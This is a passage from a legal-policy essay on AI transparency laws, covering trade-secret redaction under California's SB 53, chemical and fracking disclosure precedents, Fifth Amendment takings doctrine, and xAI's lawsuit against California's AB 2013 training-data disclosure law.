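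### A public-interest limit and a way to contest redactions

The first of Hattingh's two proposed remedies would bar developers from withholding a trade secret if disclosing it is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still withhold the information for other reasons, such as national security, and the law could explicitly exempt specific items, such as model weights.

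In the invented paragraph, this limit would clearly cover the scores and the threshold. It would probably cover the fact that extra training added nine points, but perhaps not what the training consisted of. The developer could write "with further training that we do not describe", and a competitor would learn much less from that than from the original sentence.

Under the second remedy, the developer sends its proposed redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general, who checks them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objects, the developer gets a hearing and a chance to suggest another way to convey the information, and then publishes the revised document. Hattingh leaves open whether the review should be compulsory, how heavy the developer's burden of justification should be, and whether an independent body should do the review instead. He considers the first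 remedy more important, partly because companies that come to expect complete secrecy may have a stronger constitutional objection to a later law that ends it.

I think the procedure matters at least as much. A developer that wants to hide an embarrassing score can persuade itself that the public is reasonably informed without it. Few companies are large frontier developers, so the state would have only a few dozen documents a year to review. But it would need staff who understand them and a safe place to keep them.

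Bommasani and colleagues, whose report helped shape SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with independent checks on developers' safety claims. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

### How chemical and fracking laws handle the problem

American chemical law has required public disclosure while protecting trade secrets for decades. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 lets a company withhold a hazardous chemical's exact identity from the public, but the company must name the general class the chemical belongs to. It must also send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) an unredacted filing with its reasons for withholding the identity. It has to show, among other things, that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm and that competitors couldn't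 identify the chemical by reverse engineering. Anyone can petition the EPA to review the claim, and the company can be fined if the claim is frivolous.

Even if the trade secret claim succeeds, officials must disclose the chemical's harmful health effects to anyone who asks. This rule is the most useful precedent for AI because it keeps the recipe secret while disclosing the hazard. In the invented paragraph, the equivalent would be to withhold the training method and publish the scores.

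In 2016, Congress tightened the confidentiality rules in a second chemical law, the Toxic Substances Control Act. Companies must now justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and the EPA must review most claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of other claims. Claims generally expire after ten years unless the company renews them. A one-year limit would make more sense for an AI training method that rivals may match in six months.

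Checks on trade secret claims are weaker in fracking, where companies inject fluid into rock to release oil and gas. Companies report the fluid's ingredients on a public website, FracFocus, and in many states they have decided for themselves what to withhold. In 2015 the EPA analysed about 39,000 of these reports and found that companies had withheld 11% of the ingredients, with at least one missing from more than 70% of the reports. By contrast, companies have claimed trade secrets in only a tiny share of their reports under the 1986 law. This is only suggestive evidence that having to justify a claim discourages weak ones, because the industries and chemicals also differ.

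Wyoming was an early exception, since companies there had to ask a state official to approve each trade secret claim. Environmental groups sued because they thought the official was approving claims too easily. In 2014 the state's supreme court sent the case back to examine more closely whether the ingredients were trade secrets, and a 2015 settlement required companies to give fuller reasons for their claims. A review procedure may therefore achieve little unless outsiders can challenge the reviewer's decisions.

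The way a report is organized can also reduce the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. Kate Konschnik and Archana Dayalu found in 2016 that fracking companies withheld less when they listed all the chemicals in a well together, without saying which product contained which. An AI developer could similarly publish every dangerous-capability score for a model without saying which training method produced it.

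Some state laws go further and put safety ahead of trade secrecy. Hattingh cites a California statute that denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania storage tank rules that can require disclosure of information about public health or the environment even if it is a trade secret.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's top court took a case-by-case approach to trade secret claims in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. She asked how the check worked, as EU data protection law entitled her to do, and Dun & Bradstreet replied that the details were trade secrets.

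The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company believed some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore invalid.

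The ruling rejects SB 53's approach, which lets the owner of a trade secret judge its own claim. But the ruling is based on a person's right to information about a decision that affected her. Nobody has a comparable right to read an AI developer's safety report, so the ruling doesn't oblige the Commission to review what developers leave out of their public summaries under the Code.

Weighing each case can also be slow. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was inadequate, but the parties were still arguing over what the company had to disclose when the EU court ruled more than five years later. Developers retire models every few months, so a regulator would need to decide within weeks.

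### The developers' case for broad exemptions

If an official wrongly orders a developer to publish a training method, every competitor can use it and no appeal will restore the secret, whereas a wrongly redacted passage can be published later. This is a good argument for a hearing and a right of appeal before anything is released, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide alone, since the public may also suffer permanent harm if it learns of a danger too late.

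Developers also regard much of their safety work as commercially valuable. Martinez quotes a law firm's report that companies see their safety protocols and mitigation strategies as competitive advantages, and a 2023 comment in which Anthropic warned that audits "can expose confidential and proprietary information". If competitors could read every new test, a developer would have less reason to pay for one, which could matter for an expensive test like the one with 40 volunteers. A developer that has to publish only its scores can still keep the test's design secret.

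Vague limits on redaction create a risk for careful companies too. Two reasonable lawyers could disagree about what the public needs to know to be "reasonably" informed, and a developer that guesses wrong might face a fine. A state could remove most of this risk by fining only developers that ignore a decision or claim trade secrets in bad faith.

The most serious objection to a narrow exemption is that developers might respond by writing less. SB 53 lets them choose how much detail to include in a summary, so a developer that expected to lose a dispute over redacting a score could omit the score from the start. Hattingh accepts that his proposal would leave companies this freedom. A limit on redactions would therefore work only if the law also listed the facts that every report must contain. These could include the score on each dangerous-capability test, the threshold, the number of participants,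 and whether the developer tested the model without its safeguards, all of which would be of very little use to a competitor.

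## When a disclosure law takes a company's property

If a law required developers to publish certain facts even when they were trade secrets, a developer could argue that the state had taken its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", and this rule also binds the states. A taking can be an outright seizure, as when a city takes a house to build a road, or a restriction so severe that it has much the same effect. Publication ends a trade secret, so the owner can argue that forced disclosure destroys the property entirely.

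The Constitution allows takings if the government pays for them, so a developer with a good claim may get money rather than an order that blocks the law. Courts have said little about how this works for trade secrets. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) reports that only one court has ever struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets.

### Pesticide data and cigarette ingredients

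The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property. A company has to register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it submitted. The EPA wanted to use these studies when it assessed competitors' products, and to publish some of them. The result depended on what the law said about secrecy when Monsanto submitted each study:

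| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law said then | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | It made no promise of secrecy | No taking |
| From then until September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish a study marked as a trade secret, or use it for a competitor, without permission | A taking, unless Monsanto received enough compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could use and publish studies, within limits | No taking |

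From 1972 to 1978, Monsanto could reasonably rely on the government's promise. After 1978, it knew the EPA might use or publish its studies, but it submitted them anyway to get the registrations. Justice O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the studies submitted before 1972. She thought Monsanto could have expected secrecy for those too, because a federal law already made it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets.

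Monsanto could not stop the EPA from using its studies, even those covered by the promise. The statute required competitors to pay Monsanto if they relied on the studies, and an arbitrator would set the amount if the companies couldn't agree. If that payment was too low, Monsanto could sue the federal government for the rest. The Court saw no reason to block a law when the owner could get compensation afterwards.

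In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a 1996 Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The law let the state publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. The companies argued that competitors would use the lists to copy their recipes. The court ruled for the companies by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication would completely destroy the companies' property. The other thought the rule on complete losses applied only to land, but that the law failed a more flexible test. That judge wanted the state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroyed valuable secrets.

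The tobacco companies won even though the state had not promised them secrecy, so the lack of a promise doesn't always defeat a claim. The state also had no procedure for compensating them, which Musser considers the reason the court struck down the whole statute.

### The total-loss rule and the Penn Central factors

Under the total-loss rule, a regulation is a taking if it removes "all economically beneficial use" of the property, no matter how good the government's reasons are. The rule comes from a 1992 case about a man who could no longer build on his two beachfront lots.

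For smaller losses, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. The owner lost. The factors are:

- how much economic value the owner loses
- how far the law upsets reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it spent its money
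- the character of the government's action, including whether it resembles a seizure or an ordinary regulation for the public's benefit.

The total-loss rule gives very different results depending on how a court defines the property. Suppose a developer's training know-how is worth $1 billion because competitors don't have it, and publishing one technique would reduce that value by $20 million. The developer would lose all the value of that secret but only 2% of the value of its know-how. In land cases, courts usually consider the whole plot rather than just the part an owner can't build on. If courts treated each trade secret as separate property, a company could divide its know-how into hundreds of secrets and claim a total loss whenever it had to publish one.

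The developer could also keep using the technique after publishing it, as Philip Morris could have kept making the same cigarettes. The best counterargument is that a trade secret, unlike land, consists entirely of the right to keep others out. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Supreme Court has not chosen between them.

In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the *Penn Central* factors to an Oregon law that let officials publish drug makers' trade secrets about prices if the public interest required it. The court accepted that publication could destroy a secret's value but still rejected the drug makers' challenge to the law as a whole.

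### Three disclosures compared

The more detail a law demands, the stronger a developer's claim becomes. Here is how a court might treat three disclosures under the *Penn Central* factors:

| | Summary of data sources | Safety-testing method | Full training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost | Little or none | What competitors save by not designing their own test | Much of the developer's lead, until competitors catch up |
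| Expectation of secrecy | Weak | Mixed | Strong |
| Character of the law | Information for customers | Protection against serious harm | Mostly a transfer to competitors |
| Probable result | No taking | Uncertain, but the state has a good case | A taking |

A general summary of data sources may not contain a trade secret, in which case the claim fails before a court weighs anything else. A competitor learns almost nothing from a statement that a model was trained on public websites and licensed books. A complete list of the licensed collections, with the size of each, would be much closer to a trade secret.

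The testing method is the hardest case. The state could argue that people need to know how a developer decided its model was safe, and that the developer loses only the few million dollars a competitor might save. But a judge could ask why the state can't publish just the scores and have a regulator review the method in confidence. Massachusetts lost its case even though its law also had a public health purpose.

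A state that required a developer to disclose its full training recipe would probably have to pay compensation, because competitors would get most of the benefit. The developer might even persuade a court to apply the total-loss rule, since the recipe is most of what it has to protect apart from the weights.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their generative AI systems. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers must also say whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, when they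 collected it, how they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data.

The law covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies. Unlike SB 53, it does not let developers remove trade secrets from their disclosures.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

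xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) treats the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, as trade secrets. Its boldest argument relies on a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that California could not let union organisers onto farms without paying the farmers. The Court held that a law which takes away an owner's right to exclude others is automatically a taking. xAI argues that AB 2013 does this to trade secrets, because the right to exclude is all they consist of.

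xAI also argues that it would win under *Penn Central*, though it reserves the right to ask the Supreme Court to overrule that case. It says the disclosures would let competitors find the data they were missing, while ordinary customers care how a model performs and couldn't use a list of datasets.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) answers that journalists and researchers can use such information on the public's behalf. For instance, the dates of the data show where a model's knowledge may be outdated, and the sources help outsiders judge whether somebody could have planted harmful material in the data. Hattingh knows of no company that has won by arguing that publishing a trade secret is automatically a taking. But the argument has some chance of succeeding, because one of the two majority judges in *Philip Morris* accepted a version of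 it.

### Why xAI lost in March

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. California had argued that xAI had no right to sue yet, and he disagreed, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI. But he found xAI unlikely to win its property claim, since it had not shown that the summary would reveal a trade secret.

xAI had mostly described the industry instead of its own data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), its complaint admitted that many developers' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that xAI's were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". He accepted that "hypothetically, datasets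 and details about them could be trade secrets", as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report.

Bernal therefore did not have to decide whether forcing a company to publish a real trade secret is a taking. xAI could try again with specific examples filed under seal. Its own short summary makes that argument harder, because it suggests that a developer can cover the topics in general terms without revealing any secrets. xAI replies that California might find the summary inadequate and demand more.

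### The free-speech claim

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things, even if they are true. A law that compels speech usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means that the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Most laws fail this test. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a company to give customers facts about its product.

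xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. Bernal thought AB 2013 was different because it helps customers choose between products. He applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary. He doubted that the summaries would be useless to every customer, but the evidence didn't yet show whether the law required too much. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

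He also rejected, for now, xAI's argument that the law is too vague to follow. xAI objected that the law does not define "dataset", but the company used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the rest of the case. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California, compared the summary to an ingredient label. It asked the Ninth Circuit to use an even more lenient test, for disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for relaxed review. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not ruled by November 28, so developers still had to publish their summaries.

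A ruling for xAI could make other transparency laws easier to challenge, including those that let developers redact trade secrets. Redaction protects a developer's property, but the developer still has to publish the other information the law requires.

### What the summaries reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published summaries under AB 2013. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups its sources into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI covers its systems together instead of listing each one's sources, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI uses similarly broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material.

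Hattingh treats Anthropic's summary as comparable in scope to OpenAI's. Even before the law took effect, Anthropic named much the same sources in the reports it published with its models: the public web, data from other companies, paid contractors, users who had agreed to share their conversations, and synthetic data. It also said that it removed duplicates and that its web crawler did not enter password-protected pages.

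A competitor could have guessed nearly all of this. If California accepts such summaries, they are strong evidence that AB 2013 takes nothing of value. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for this level of detail to count as a trade secret. xAI argues in its appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what to collect. That could be true of a source nobody else had thought of, but not of "public internet data".

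The public also learns little from the summaries. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings may find a source and a date range to investigate, but no list of works. California could require more detail, but that would strengthen xAI's property claim.

### What could xAI have expected?

A developer has a stronger claim under *Penn Central* if it invested before it had reason to expect a disclosure law. xAI says that it began building its models in early 2023, nearly a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and that it relied on a long tradition of state and federal trade secret protection. It particularly objects that the law applies retroactively, back to 2022.

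Hattingh replies that this tradition has always balanced secrecy against the public's interest in information. For example, California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. Summaries of AI training data are also a new kind of information, and no law had guaranteed their protection. A company that entered a new and barely regulated industry in 2023 should have expected new rules.

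The dates of xAI's own models weaken its claim further:

| Model | Release | Stage of AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Under debate |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |

xAI's expectations were most reasonable for Grok-1, but information about that model's data is probably worth very little now. The information about Grok-4 is worth more, but xAI released that model ten months after the governor signed the law. It can still argue that it collected some of Grok-4's data earlier, before it had any warning.

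Advance warning can't settle every case. If it did, a state could take any property without payment by announcing its plans early enough. The Supreme Court rejected that idea in 2001, when it let a landowner challenge a restriction that was already in force when he acquired the land. xAI's appeal to tradition would also be much stronger if California demanded a full training recipe. Courts have protected manufacturing methods for well over a century, and no developer had reason to expect that it would have to publish its recipe.

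Hattingh worries more that the rules lawmakers write now will shape what companies can reasonably expect later. LawAI, a legal think tank, says redaction clauses like SB 53's reduce the risk of takings claims today. But if a state repealed its redaction clause in 2030, developers could say they had relied on it for years when designing safety tests, much as Monsanto relied on the promise it had between 1972 and 1978.

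This is a drawback of broad exemptions, but probably a manageable one. Permission to redact a document is weaker than a promise that the rules will never change. A legislature could state in the law that it may narrow the exemption for future models, so that developers know the terms before they pay for new tests.

### Musser's advice to lawmakers

Musser makes four suggestions for lawmakers who want to avoid losing a takings case. One is to rely less on disclosure and instead set performance standards for AI systems. Musser's example is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed that a system usually can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once, so lawmakers turned to disclosure instead of choosing one. But disclosing that a dataset is biased doesn't make the system fairer, and companies might prefer a clear numerical limit that lets them keep their data secret.

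This works best where officials can measure the risk they want to reduce. For instance, a state could require that a hired team of hackers fail to copy a developer's weights, without making the developer publish any details of its security. It works less well for the risk that a model will deceive its developer, because experts haven't agreed on how to measure that risk. Enacting such a requirement may also be harder than drafting it, because Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with stricter obligations than SB 53, which he later signed.

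Musser also advises lawmakers not to promise secrecy for information that companies submit to the government. The advice is based on *Monsanto*, where the company had no claim for studies it submitted after the law warned it that they might be published. But Monsanto received a registration in return, whereas American developers don't need a licence to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit and make farmers give up part of their crop in exchange. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. A state would therefore have a better argument for requiring disclosure about a model that can help people make weapons than about an ordinary chatbot.

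A law that promises no secrecy also has a practical drawback, because developers will put less in their reports if they think officials may publish everything. It would be better for the law to list what officials may publish and when, and to promise secrecy for the rest.

Musser thinks perhaps the most important suggestion is to give companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration. A court would then have little reason to strike down the whole law, because a company that lost property could be paid for it. In principle, California's courts can already award compensation for takings, but a company may argue that this isn't enough. In 2023, another federal appeals court let drug makers seek an order against a Minnesota law that made them give away insulin, because they would otherwise have had to sue for payment repeatedly. A developer that has to publish something with every new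 model could make the same argument.

A compensation procedure would also show lawmakers what a disclosure costs. A training method loses most of its value as a secret once competitors work it out, so a state with a limited budget would have good reason to wait a few months before requiring disclosure, or to ask for something less valuable. The price would be hard to set, as the dispute over Comet's damages showed, and the arbitrator would need to see the secret. In *Monsanto*, competitors paid because the EPA knew which of them had relied on a study. Nobody would know which developers had used a published training method, so taxpayers would probably have to pay.

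Musser tells lawmakers to prepare to defend their laws in court. The government doesn't always have to pay for property it destroys in an emergency, and states have more freedom when they protect public health. The emergency argument is weak for a routine annual report, though it could help if officials had to warn the public about a model that was already causing harm. The health argument is better, but *Philip Morris* shows that it can fail when the link between the disclosure and public health is uncertain. Before passing a disclosure law, a state should therefore record what people would do differently with the information.

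Compensation would not help California against xAI's free-speech claim, because the state can't make compelled speech lawful by paying for it. Requiring developers to report to officials in confidence would be safer against both the property and free-speech claims, since confidential reports keep the information secret and courts tend to treat required reports to the government more leniently than forced public statements. But outsiders couldn't see the evidence and would have to trust the officials' judgment of it.
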